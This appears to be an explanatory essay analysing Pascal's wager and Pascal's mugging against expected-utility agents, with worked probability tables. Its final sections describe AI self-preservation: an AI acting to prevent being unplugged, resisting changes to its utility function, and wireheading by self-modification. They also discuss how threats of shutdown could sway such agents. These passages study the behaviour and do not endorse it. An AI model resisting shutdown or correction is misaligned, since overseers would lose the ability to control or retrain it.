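# Pascal's Wager Against Utility-Maximising Agents: Which Wagers Could Exploit Them, and What Numbers They Should Demand

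## What a Pascal-style wager needs from its target

A Pascal-style wager is an offer or threat that relies on a very small probability of a very large gain or loss to persuade its target. It is named after the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued in his *Pensées* that a person unsure whether God exists should bet on God, because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is finite. Later writers built versions with finite stakes. In the best known, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a small payment and promises or threatens something enormous. The target thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but may pay anyway if it decides by multiplying probabilities by values.

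Pascal's reader wants to be happy and to live forever. Suppose the target is instead a Bayesian agent that wants neither. It assigns probabilities to hypotheses, updates them on evidence by Bayes's theorem, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Infinite values do not affect its choices, and it gives no weight to its own survival. What could a mugger say to persuade such an agent?

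To exploit a utility-maximising agent, a stranger would have to name something the agent values. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses the stock example of an AI whose only goal is paperclips. A stranger threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. According to the paper, a one-in-a-trillion probability that the threat is credible would be enough to make the AI comply. Whether that is right depends on a few quantities that decision theory defines exactly.

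### Utilities, probabilities and evidence

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In Arbital's *Utility function*, an agent assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given that choice. An even chance of chocolate or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the agent would rather have vanilla for certain. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70%, the expected utility is 5.6, and the agent prefers the gamble.

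None of this requires the agent to be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a man who would sacrifice his own life rather than let his child die, and a utility function can represent that preference as easily as a taste for chocolate. The same entry uses an umbrella to explain why the order of the outcomes is not enough to settle the choice. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10, carrying the umbrella 5 and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

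Decision theorists measure the gaps between outcomes by asking which gambles the agent would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. This method makes large stakes hard to dismiss. If an outcome is a million times as good for the agent as one happy day, the agent is indifferent between the day and a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome, so an agent unwilling to make any such swap has a different utility function.

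An agent's prior is the probability it gives a hypothesis before seeing some evidence. To update on that evidence, the agent should multiply its prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The result is its posterior odds. In *Bayes' rule*, Yudkowsky (2016) takes logarithms to turn this multiplication into addition, so that evidence can be counted in bits, each of which doubles the odds.

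*How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, on Read the Sequences, uses the example of a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets. A black box always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for a losing ticket a quarter of the time. A beep is therefore four times as likely from the winner, which makes it 2 bits of evidence. It moves the odds that a ticket is the winner from 1:131,115,984 to 1:32,778,996. Beeps from ten independent boxes supply 20 bits, a likelihood ratio of about a million to one. But about 125 losing tickets would also make all ten beep on average, so a ticket that does is still probably a loser. Reaching even odds takes about 27 bits.

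People meet evidence of this strength every day. In *strong evidence is common*, Xu says that when he tells someone his name is Mark Xu, the odds that it is go from perhaps 1:1,000,000 to 20:1, which is roughly 24 bits of evidence from two words. A mugger's words are much weaker evidence for his claim, because a fraud would say them too. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) count his request as evidence against his powers, since someone with such powers would hardly need to take a wallet. If a real wizard were a hundred times less likely than a fraud to demand money in an alley, the demand would provide between 6 and 7 bits of evidence against his being a wizard.

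### The wager and its finite versions

Pascal never finished the *Pensées*, and the argument that philosophers now discuss is tidier than his notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets it out as a decision table, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

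Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be finite utilities. Wagering for God has an expected utility of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁, which is infinite for every p above zero. Wagering against God has an expected utility of p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. If rational people give God's existence some positive probability and maximise expected utility, they will wager for God however small p is.

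Pascal's argument can work with a finite reward, so it does not need the infinite entry that many philosophers reject. The standard theory also excludes that entry, because its utility functions assign only real numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains. Hájek and Jackson observe in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that Pascal was addressing a finite number of people. One of them assigns God's existence the smallest positive probability, and a finite reward large enough to persuade that person will also persuade the rest.

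Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, named the finite problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation, and the resulting number is far larger than the number of atoms in the known universe. Yudkowsky worried that an AI would insist on calculating the probability where a human would laugh. Even if that probability had as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible is long, followed by a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give pretty much 3^^^^3. He had no satisfactory solution, but wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

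*Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), uses smaller numbers and works through the arithmetic in full. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he has to bargain. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep a promise at perhaps one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 20,000 livres, which is 2,000 times the contents of Pascal's wallet. Pascal is not persuaded, because he doubts that the man has that much money, and the probability he assigns to being paid falls as the promise grows. The mugger then offers happy days instead of money. He claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite number of them, and Pascal's utility function has no upper bound on the total value of happy days.

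Pascal assigns a probability of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) to the mugger having the powers he claims, and one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) to his having them and also keeping his word. The wallet is worth one happy day, or 1 Util, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in exchange. The expected return is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 Utils, which is 99 more than the wallet is worth. Pascal raises doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that the offer involves none, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

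### When paying is worth the cost

Bostrom's Pascal never asks how likely the happy days are if he keeps his wallet. Hiller and Hasan have a stranger step into the alley to point out that expected value depends on what happens if Pascal declines as well as if he accepts.

Call the cost of paying c. Call the size of the stake V, measured in the agent's own utility as the gap between the good outcome and its absence. Then:

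- Expected utility of paying = P(good outcome if it pays) × V − c + everything else
- Expected utility of refusing = P(good outcome if it refuses) × V + everything else

The upper line minus the lower is D × V − c, where D is the difference between the two probabilities. The agent should therefore pay only if **D × V > c**, which means D must exceed the break-even probability, c / V. For Bostrom's Pascal, that is 1 / 10¹⁸. If the mugger makes a threat, the good outcome is that he does not carry it out, and D is how much paying raises the probability of that outcome.

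The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* derives from Pascal's text the rule that the fair price of a gamble is the chance of winning times the winnings. This is the payment condition for a game that nobody can win without playing. A mugging can have other outcomes. The mugger might reward people who refuse him, or, as Hájek and Jackson suggest, respond to payment with many days of misery. Each further outcome needs its own D and V, and the agent has to add up the products.

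The table keeps Bostrom's stake and price fixed and varies the probabilities. Only the top row comes from his dialogue, and it relies on his unstated assumption that refusing brings no chance of the reward.

| Chance that the mugger has the power | Chance of the days if Pascal pays | Chance of the days if he refuses | D | D × V − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 | 10⁻¹⁶ | +99 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.995 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | −0.5 |
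| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 | −1 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | −2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | −21 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 | 10⁻¹⁷ | +9 |

In four of the rows, Pascal is equally confident that the mugger has the power, yet he should pay in some and refuse in others. In the bottom row, he thinks the power is a hundred times less likely but should still pay, because this mugger, if real, delivers only to those who pay. An agent should therefore estimate how much paying raises the probability that the mugger delivers, rather than only the probability that he could.

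The symmetry argument also applies here. One reader commented under Yudkowsky's post that typing QWERTYUIOP might, for all anyone knows, cause vast suffering somewhere, but nobody avoids typing it, because nothing makes the harm more likely if they type it than if they don't. Another replied that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan side with symmetry. They argue that, from Pascal's perspective, he has no reason to expect more from the remote possibilities that follow payment than from those that follow refusal.

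How closely the two chances must match depends on V. With Bostrom's numbers, rough symmetry is enough, because the offer stops being worth taking once the chance of getting the days after refusing reaches 99% of the chance after paying. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the match would have to be almost perfect, and Yudkowsky worried that "tiny differentials" between tiny probabilities would then determine everything the AI did. Hiller and Hasan's point about the wallet does not remove this worry, because it lowers the chance that the mugger has powers but can still leave D above zero.

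In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes a mugging in which the story itself includes the difference the payment would make. A man in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a plague is coming, that the brewery also makes the only vaccine, and that its factory is £2 short on the electricity bill, so buying one more pint would save humanity. Pascal gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation, or a tenth of a life once he allows for a 99% chance that humanity dies out early anyway. Because the story already includes the effect of his payment, its probability can stand in for D, but only if no equally likely story has the pint doing harm.

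Evidential decision theorists read "if it pays" as an ordinary conditional probability, so the agent's choice can be evidence about the world, while causal decision theorists count only what the choice causes. Both readings give the same D unless the choice is evidence about something already settled, as it would be with a mugger who picks his victims by predicting who will pay.

### Three meanings of "bounded"

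Writers on these problems use "bounded" for several different limits, and each limit acts on a different part of the payment condition.

A bounded utility function has an upper and a lower limit, which caps V. If Pascal's utilities spanned no more than 10¹⁵ Utils, then at D = 10⁻¹⁶ no promise could be worth more than a tenth of a Util to him, and he would keep his wallet. Decision theorists disagree about whether utilities should have such limits. Hájek and Jackson list Hardin and Joyce among those who insist on them, and Fishburn among the defenders of unbounded utility.

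The economist Herbert Simon coined "bounded rationality" with limited computation in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term to his wish for a theory that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. Yudkowsky used "bounded" in this sense when he imagined an AI running "some bounded analogue of Solomonoff induction", an ideal method of prediction that no real computer can carry out in full. Such an agent may have no limit on its utilities, but it has trouble estimating D, a small difference between two small numbers. If it can estimate each of Bostrom's probabilities only to within 1%, and the two are nearly equal, it cannot tell whether paying helps or hurts.

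A probability cutoff makes the agent treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Hájek and Jackson quote Nicholas Smith's version, which holds that in any lottery there is some probability below which a rational agent need not consider the outcomes. With a cutoff at one in a trillion, Pascal would ignore Bostrom's mugger whatever the mugger offered. A cutoff is easily confused with a lower bound on the probabilities an agent assigns, which helps the mugger. If Pascal never puts the chance of delivery below 10⁻¹⁶, however large the promise, the mugger can make the wager worth taking by promising enough.

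### Exploitation and bad bets

Exploiting an agent means getting something from it through a claim that is easy to make and works whether or not it is true, or through a series of bets that is certain to leave the agent worse off.

Bostrom's mugger gets Pascal's money just by telling a story, and Pascal would have paid a fraud and a real Operator alike. Yudkowsky asked himself whether his own reluctance to pay was an instinct against arguments "anyone could make". Anyone who learns the words can collect if the payment does not depend on whether the claim is true.

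The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a small example of a sure loss. An agent believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. It will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for the matching bet on its negation. Because its beliefs are inconsistent, it spends $1.02 to receive exactly $1 whether or not the statement is true, even if nobody lies to it.

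Plenty of bad bets involve no exploitation. An agent that overestimates the chance of rain and carries an umbrella all summer bets badly, but nobody gains by it. Hájek and Jackson imagine someone who reasons that any silent stranger in a stadium might be a secret benefactor, and so gives wallets away. That would be ruinous, but no stranger has made a claim. A tiny probability of winning doesn't make a bet a trick, either. Hájek and Jackson also borrow a case from Kaczmarek, in which a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives and will release it, in return for a wallet, if it snows in Los Angeles next week. The odds are very low, yet they find it more reasonable to pay here than in the alley. One difference is that the odds depend on the weather, and an agent can look up how often it snows in Los Angeles. If the agent can also inspect the medicine, a warlord who has none would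 get nothing.

Repeated muggings do not guarantee a loss either. An agent that pays a thousand muggers on Bostrom's terms gives up a thousand happy days, and the chance that at least one mugger delivers is about one in ten trillion. By the agent's own reckoning, it has still gained 99,000 Utils in expectation, and its preferences are consistent. To show that the agent made a mistake, a critic has to dispute its utilities, its decision rule, or the value of D it assigned to a promise any passer-by could have made.

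## Agents indifferent to infinite stakes

An agent can be indifferent to infinities in four ways, which lead to different choices. A finite-valued agent gives every outcome a finite utility, though heaven's may be enormous. An infinity-ignoring agent accepts that some outcomes are infinitely good but leaves them out of its calculations. A levelling agent includes them, so any two acts with infinite expected utility tie. A chance-maximising agent picks whichever act makes an infinitely good outcome most likely, without multiplying that probability by infinity.

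| Agent | Response to Pascal's wager | Response to a choice between a 1% and a 50% chance of heaven |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-valued | Wagers if the chance of heaven times its value exceeds the cost | Takes the 50% chance |
| Infinity-ignoring | Compares only the earthly costs and benefits | Indifferent |
| Levelling | Ranks wagering no higher than tossing a coin over it | Indifferent |
| Chance-maximising | Wagers at any earthly cost | Takes the 50% chance |

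The choice in the right-hand column comes from Bostrom's *Infinite utility* (1998), a message to the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for future technology argued about philosophy. Bostrom said he would definitely prefer the 50% chance. Most people would agree, which counts against two of the four agents.

### Finite values and ignored infinities

Hájek and Jackson use an imaginary dial to explain why standard decision theory rules out infinite utilities. Suppose an agent prefers heaven to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing. The dial sets the chance of getting heaven rather than nothing. The agent prefers this gamble to the dollar when the dial is at 1, but prefers the dollar when it is at 0. The theory's continuity axiom requires some setting in between at which the agent is indifferent. If heaven has infinite utility, there is no such setting, because the agent prefers the gamble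 at every chance above zero.

An agent that places a finite value on heaven does have a point of indifference, from which we can calculate that value. Suppose the agent values each dollar equally and is indifferent between a dollar and a one-in-a-trillion chance of heaven. Heaven is then worth a trillion dollars to it, and it should pay up to a billion dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance. Pascal can no longer argue that any chance of heaven, however small, justifies the wager, but he can still persuade this agent if the chance is high enough for the price.

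An agent that ignores infinite payoffs counts only the earthly entries in Pascal's table. It declines the wager if the burdens of piety in this life outweigh the benefits. It would also refuse to pay a penny for a 99% chance of heaven. *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* criticises a similar habit in people who dismiss an argument as Pascal's wager once they hear of a big payoff, without checking whether the probability is small. Its examples are cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and the possibility that physics is infinite. It argues that both deserve substantial probability, whatever their payoffs.

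Ignoring infinite stakes causes a further difficulty if the agent cares about everyone equally. As Bostrom pointed out, a universe with infinitely many people contains infinite pleasure and infinite pain whatever anyone does. An agent that ignores such universes has to plan as though it lived in a finite one, even if it thinks its universe is probably infinite.

### Why a coin toss does as well as wagering

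The levelling agent uses Pascal's arithmetic, in which any positive probability multiplied by ∞ is ∞. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) argues that this arithmetic makes the wager invalid, meaning that its conclusion does not follow even if every premise is true.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility is

½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite number) = ∞,

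which is exactly what wagering outright would give. Wagering only if a die lands on six has the same expected utility, and so does wagering only if a lottery ticket wins. Decision theorists call these mixed strategies, because chance decides between the available acts. Pascal's premises require an agent to choose an act with the highest expected utility, but they give it no reason to prefer wagering to any of these.

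Hájek then extends the argument to every other act. A person who goes for a beer instead of thinking about God might still end up wagering for God, and so might a person who takes up devil worship. If a rational agent assigns this a positive probability whatever it does, every act has infinite expected utility. Hájek and Jackson add that someone still deliberating about the wager already has infinite expected utility, and might as well keep deliberating.

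Pascal multiplied by infinity so that his argument would work however small the probability of God's existence was, but this also makes it irrelevant how likely an act is to end in wagering. A levelling agent therefore has no reason to prefer wagering, or any other act. If a mugger demands its wallet, paying and refusing have the same expected utility. Hájek thinks the result refutes using infinite utilities in this way, since practical reasoning is plainly not useless.

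*Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha, 2007) identifies the axioms of decision theory that fail when utilities can be infinite. One requires an agent to prefer a gamble with better prizes if the probabilities stay the same. But if a gamble offers some chance of heaven, raising the consolation prize from 0 to 1 leaves its expected utility at ∞. Another axiom requires an agent to prefer a better chance of the better prize, and an agent violates it by being indifferent between a 1% and a 50% chance of heaven.

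### Rival gods and the 1998 exchange

The many-gods objection, which Hájek traces to Diderot, is probably the best-known reply to Pascal. Other gods might offer infinite rewards, and one of them might reward atheists. If each has a nonzero probability of existing, wagering on any of them has infinite expected utility, so Pascal has given no reason to wager on his God rather than another.

This reply works only if the agent is indifferent between unequal chances of an infinite reward. In *Common objections to Pascal's wager* (2012), St Peter offers a newcomer a choice of two doors. Door A leads to heaven, while door B gives a one-in-a-billion chance of heaven and otherwise leads to annihilation. Anyone who even slightly prefers door A should bet on the most likely god rather than treat all gods alike.

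Another version of the objection is that the infinite payoffs cancel out. In *Re: Pascal's Wager* (5 December 1998), Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that more probable systems with infinite payoffs, which require fewer assumptions, "cancel out the two-sided wager". Four days later, Bostrom argued that every human action seems to have infinite expected utility, because each has some chance of leading to eternal bliss. Fabulich replied in *Re: Infinite utility* (1998) that the chance of eternal damnation cancelled this out.

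In his answer to Fabulich (1998), also headed *Re: Infinite utility*, Bostrom argued that infinite utilities cannot cancel, because subtraction is not defined for infinite cardinals, which measure the sizes of infinite collections. For example, taking all the days away from an endless row of days leaves none, taking away all but the first five leaves five, and taking away every second day leaves infinitely many. Each case subtracts an infinite number of days from the same infinite number, so ∞ − ∞ has no single answer.

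The difficulty arises with just two gods, if each sends its own followers to heaven and its rival's to hell. If their probabilities are q₁ and q₂, the expected utility of backing the first would include q₁ × ∞ − q₂ × ∞, which is undefined. Backing the second has the same problem, so a levelling agent cannot even rank the two acts as equal.

Probabilities, unlike infinite utilities, can be subtracted. In a further reply the same day, Bostrom (1998) suggested a rule with two steps:

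1. For each act, take the probability that it leads to infinite utility, x, and subtract the probability that it leads to infinite negative utility, y. Reject any act for which x − y is lower than for some other act.
2. If acts remain tied, ignore the infinite outcomes and choose the act with the highest expected utility over the rest.

Under this rule, infinite payoffs drop out only if x − y is exactly equal for every act. Fabulich thought that ordinary acts met this condition. Someone's breathing might cause floods in China, he wrote, but as far as anyone knew, not breathing was just as likely to cause them. Exact equality is harder to defend for religious belief. *Common objections to Pascal's wager* asks what evidence could support such "perfect symmetry" between belief and disbelief, given that religious testimony mostly favours gods who reward belief. Under Bostrom's rule, the more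 probable systems that Yudkowsky mentioned would redirect the wager rather than cancel it, because the agent would pursue them instead of heaven.

Bostrom had suggested that people might discount future benefits, so that eternal bliss no longer adds up to infinity. Hanson (1998), also writing under *Re: Infinite utility*, concluded that the vast majority of people must discount the future, because they do not choose solely by the effect on their chance of eternal bliss.

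An agent that discounts future happiness can give some eternal heavens a finite value. If each happy year counts for 99% as much as the one before, an eternity of them is worth 100 times as much as the first year. But Hanson's inference leaves out other possible explanations for people's behaviour. They may give eternal bliss zero probability, their utilities may have an upper limit, or they may not maximise expected utility at all. Discounting also doesn't help if each moment of heaven is infinitely good, as Pascal's phrase "an infinity of infinitely happy life" suggests. Bostrom agreed with Hanson about people but had utilitarianism in mind, where the infinity can come from the number of people rather than the length of a life. Discounting cannot remove that infinity if everyone's well-being has the same weight.

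*Life after death for Pascal's Wager?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, raises a problem for agents that are unsure how to choose. If an agent is almost certain that all chances of an infinite reward are equally good, but gives a small probability to the view that larger chances are better, it will start maximising its chance of heaven. Its main view gives it no preference, so the less likely view determines its choice. An agent avoids this if its decision rule fixes indifference, but not if it treats indifference as one of several theories that might be right.

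### Relative utilities

A 50% chance of heaven seems so obviously better than a 1% chance that several philosophers have tried to build this preference into decision theory. Schlesinger proposed adding the principle that an agent should try to increase its probability of obtaining the prize. Hájek finds this plausible but observes that Pascal never used it. He also considers replacing ∞ with ω, an infinite number in John Conway's system of surreal numbers, where half of ω is less than ω. Wagering outright then beats tossing a coin to decide whether to wager. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, so heaven is no longer the best thing possible, as Pascal believed it was. Hájek thinks every repair faces this dilemma. If multiplying heaven's value by a probability leaves it unchanged, the wager is invalid, but if the value can shrink, it can also grow, which means something could be better than heaven.

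Bartha tries to escape by measuring outcomes only against each other. For ordinary utilities u, the relative utility of A to B is a ratio of distances from a chosen zero point, Z:

U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z))

Suppose Z has a utility of 0, a happy day has 1 and a happy year has 365. The year's utility relative to the day is then 365. Bartha defines an infinite ratio through preferences alone. A is infinitely good relative to B if the agent would give up B for any chance of A, however slight, and accept Z if it loses. An agent can have such preferences without assigning infinite utility to anything.

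The agent chooses between acts by measuring every outcome against the best one available. In Pascal's wager the best outcome is heaven. Relative to heaven, heaven itself has a utility of 1 and every earthly outcome has a utility of 0. If God exists with probability q, wagering scores q, and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager scores q/2. The agent prefers a 50% chance of heaven, which scores 0.5, to a 1% chance, which scores 0.01. If two gods offer equal rewards, it backs the more probable one. Bartha keeps all the standard axioms he lists except continuity.

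The wager is now valid, but only for agents that already have Pascal's preferences. Bartha says that Pascal's challenge is to make sense of his own preferences rather than to convince everyone else. A finite-valued agent would not give up every earthly good for a chance of heaven, however small, so the construction does not oblige it to wager.

Sobel objected that scales of this kind put every earthly good at zero, although Pascal surely preferred some of them to others. Bartha replies that the agent can recover those preferences by measuring earthly outcomes against another earthly outcome. This works when the available acts offer the same chance of heaven, as when the agent is choosing lunch. If one act offers even a slightly better chance than another, the agent still chooses by the score relative to heaven.

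### What it takes to move a chance-maximiser

On a scale of relative utilities, heaven can have a utility of 1 and everything else 0. An act that leads to heaven with probability P then has an expected utility of P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P, so the chance-maximising agent is maximising expected utility with a two-valued utility function. Adding damnation at −1 gives x − y, the quantity in Bostrom's first step. The agent never uses an infinite number, and it satisfies every standard axiom, including continuity.

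The chance-maximiser is nevertheless very easy to exploit. In the payment condition, D × V > c, its stake V is 1. A wallet is an earthly good, so the cost c is 0, and so is the break-even probability. Bostrom's Pascal needed D to be more than 10⁻¹⁸, but the chance-maximiser will hand over its wallet to raise its chance of heaven from 50% to 50% plus 10⁻³⁰. It would give up its house on the same terms. *Common objections to Pascal's wager* accepts this consequence for Pascal's original argument, and holds that a person should wager even if doing so felt like continuous torture.

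The agent's only protection is that its money may have better uses. If a donation elsewhere would raise the chance of heaven by more than paying the mugger would, the agent should refuse him. But he can reverse that decision by telling a slightly more credible story. The agent is just as sensitive to small changes in probability when it chooses a religion. If it thinks two gods are equally likely, a pamphlet that makes one of them a billionth more probable would determine how it spends its life.

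A mugger might also promise a better heaven. Bartha imagines two deities, Argle, who offers endless finite happiness, and Bargle, who offers endless happiness that is infinite at every moment. An agent that ranks Bargle's heaven infinitely higher will choose Bargle however improbable he is, and someone can always invent a better heaven still. Bartha suggests treating both heavens as equally good from an earthly point of view, so that only the deities' probabilities matter. The two-valued agent already does this, so muggers gain nothing by promising it a better heaven, though they can still compete on probability.

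### Finite offers

Bostrom's mugger promised a finite number of happy days, and Yudkowsky's threatened a finite number of lives. A finite-valued agent and an infinity-ignoring agent would each calculate the value of Bostrom's offer as Pascal did, and with his probabilities and utilities would also hand over the wallet.

Ignoring infinite outcomes can lead an agent to accept one gamble and refuse a better one. Suppose an agent values each extra happy day equally and gives no weight to endless happiness. It will give up one happy day for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ happy days, but not for the same chance of endless happy days, even though the endless life includes those 10¹⁸ days and more. A mugger whose infinite offer is refused can therefore succeed by promising a large enough finite number of happy days instead.

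A finite-valued agent cannot value days in this way and also rank endless happiness above every finite amount, because no finite number is larger than all the others. It must either limit the total value of happy days or leave endless happiness out of the outcomes it ranks. If it leaves endless happiness out, Pascal's original offer no longer applies, but a mugger can still promise any finite number of happy days.

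## Agents with no self to threaten

Promises of heaven or extra happy days and threats of hell all appeal to an agent's interest in its own future. A selfless agent places no intrinsic value on its own survival or experience, so pain and death matter to it only if they affect something else it values.

The mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of Pascal's own life. A selfless agent gives those days a value of 0, so D × V − c equals −c, and it keeps its wallet however honest it thinks the mugger is. The only remark that might tempt it is the mugger's claim, when Pascal asks whether the deal is legitimate, that the money will boost the economy of the Seventh Dimension and so benefit a great many orphans. Pascal leaves the orphans out of his calculation, but an agent that cares about children everywhere would have to include them.

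Yudkowsky's mugger, in the other *Pascal's Mugging*, threatens 3^^^^3 strangers from the start. That threat works on a selfless agent that values strangers' lives, but not on a selfish one. The forum post *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* tries to settle ethical questions by long-term self-interest, so it asks why the simulated people should matter, since they will never be able to help or harm anyone outside the simulation. One reader replied that the mugger could instead threaten a loss of utility 3^^^3 times what the five dollars are worth. The same wording would work on a selfless agent, and the mugger would not need to know what the agent values. The threat fails only if the agent's utility function has a limit that rules out so large a loss.

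### The threat to paperclips

A paperclip maximiser cares about neither itself nor people. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström don't specify what the stranger demands or how many paperclips are under threat. Whether the AI should give in to a one-in-a-trillion threat depends on both.

Suppose the AI's utility is the number of paperclips that ever exist, and the stranger demands resources that would have made 1,000 of them. Suppose also that a stranger whose threat is genuine will carry it out if the AI refuses, and certainly won't if the AI complies. D is then 10⁻¹², and the AI should comply if 10⁻¹² × V > 1,000, that is, if the threat covers more than 10¹⁵ paperclips.

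| Clips at risk | Expected loss from refusing | Response to a demand worth 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ clips | Refuses |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,000 clips | Indifferent |
| 10⁵⁸ | 10⁴⁶ clips | Pays |

The bottom row is roughly the number of clips the known universe could supply. Yudkowsky puts the number of atoms in it at 10⁸⁰, and a one-gram steel clip contains about 10²². Miller and his co-authors set their example in an infinitely large universe, but a threat against an agent unmoved by infinite values needs a finite number. In this row, the break-even probability falls to 10⁻⁵⁵. Even if the AI gives itself only a one-in-a-billion chance of ever converting the universe into clips, the threat puts an expected 10⁴⁹ clips at risk, and the AI still gives in.

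A stranger who threatens only the clips in a warehouse gets nothing from the AI. The number of clips cannot fall below zero, so no threat can make the AI lose more clips than it expects to exist. Promises have no such limit, because a mugger who claims to come from outside the universe can offer to make any number of clips there. It is unclear whether a sceptical prior about claims to affect many people would also cover clips.

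### Survival as a means

A mugger could also threaten to switch the AI off. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Nobody gave it a fear of death, but it can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it will act to prevent anyone from unplugging it.

Such an agent values its survival only for what it would do with the time. If an AI expects to make a billion paperclips over its working life, and nobody else would make them, a shutdown threat with a probability of 10⁻¹² carries an expected loss of a thousandth of a paperclip. If an identical copy would take over its factory, the expected loss is almost zero. But an AI that expects to turn galaxies into paperclips stands to lose nearly as much from being switched off as from the eradication programme.

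Bostrom's offer can be adapted in the same way. An AI that makes 1,000 clips a day doesn't value happy days, but it could make 10²¹ clips in 10¹⁸ extra days of operation. At Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the expected gain is 100,000 clips.

### Threats to the utility function

The mugger could threaten to change the AI's goal instead of switching it off. Omohundro imagines a malicious arsonist giving a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against everything it had valued, so its present goals give it a strong reason to prevent the change. The same reasoning applies to a paperclip maximiser considering whether to make thumbtacks instead. It judges both futures by its current goal, which is to maximise paperclips, so it prefers to keep making paperclips.

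For such an agent, having its goals rewritten can be a worse threat than being shut down. A paperclip maximiser that is shut down makes no more clips, but one rewritten to minimise them would also destroy the clips that others had made.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of the argument. In its model, an agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps by a factor γ. Each action affects the world and also selects the agent's next utility function. The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens on the board.

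Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A **hedonistic agent** judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The command gives it 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. With γ at 0.99, that is 100. It types the command and no longer has any reason to play well.
- An **ignorant agent** judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it does to itself. It sees no difference between typing the command and leaving it alone, so it might type it by accident.
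- A **realistic agent** also uses its present utility function, but predicts that its altered self would lose at chess. It leaves the command alone.

A threat to rewrite the utility function should therefore sway a realistic agent, because it can work out how many games it would lose. An ignorant agent would be unmoved, because it expects to play just as well afterwards. A hedonistic agent might pay the mugger to make the change. Everitt et al. warn that, in the worst case, a hedonistic agent that has altered itself in this way will care only about surviving to enjoy its rewards. A mugger could then frighten it with death, even though it originally valued only chess.

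*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states the assumptions behind goal preservation. The agent must evaluate future scenarios by its current utility function and be able to predict how altering itself would change its behaviour, and the function must not assign higher utility to being altered. The proof that such an agent preserves its goals also assumes that total utility is bounded, which isn't true for an agent that counts paperclips without limit. For that agent, the case for goal preservation rests on Omohundro's informal argument.

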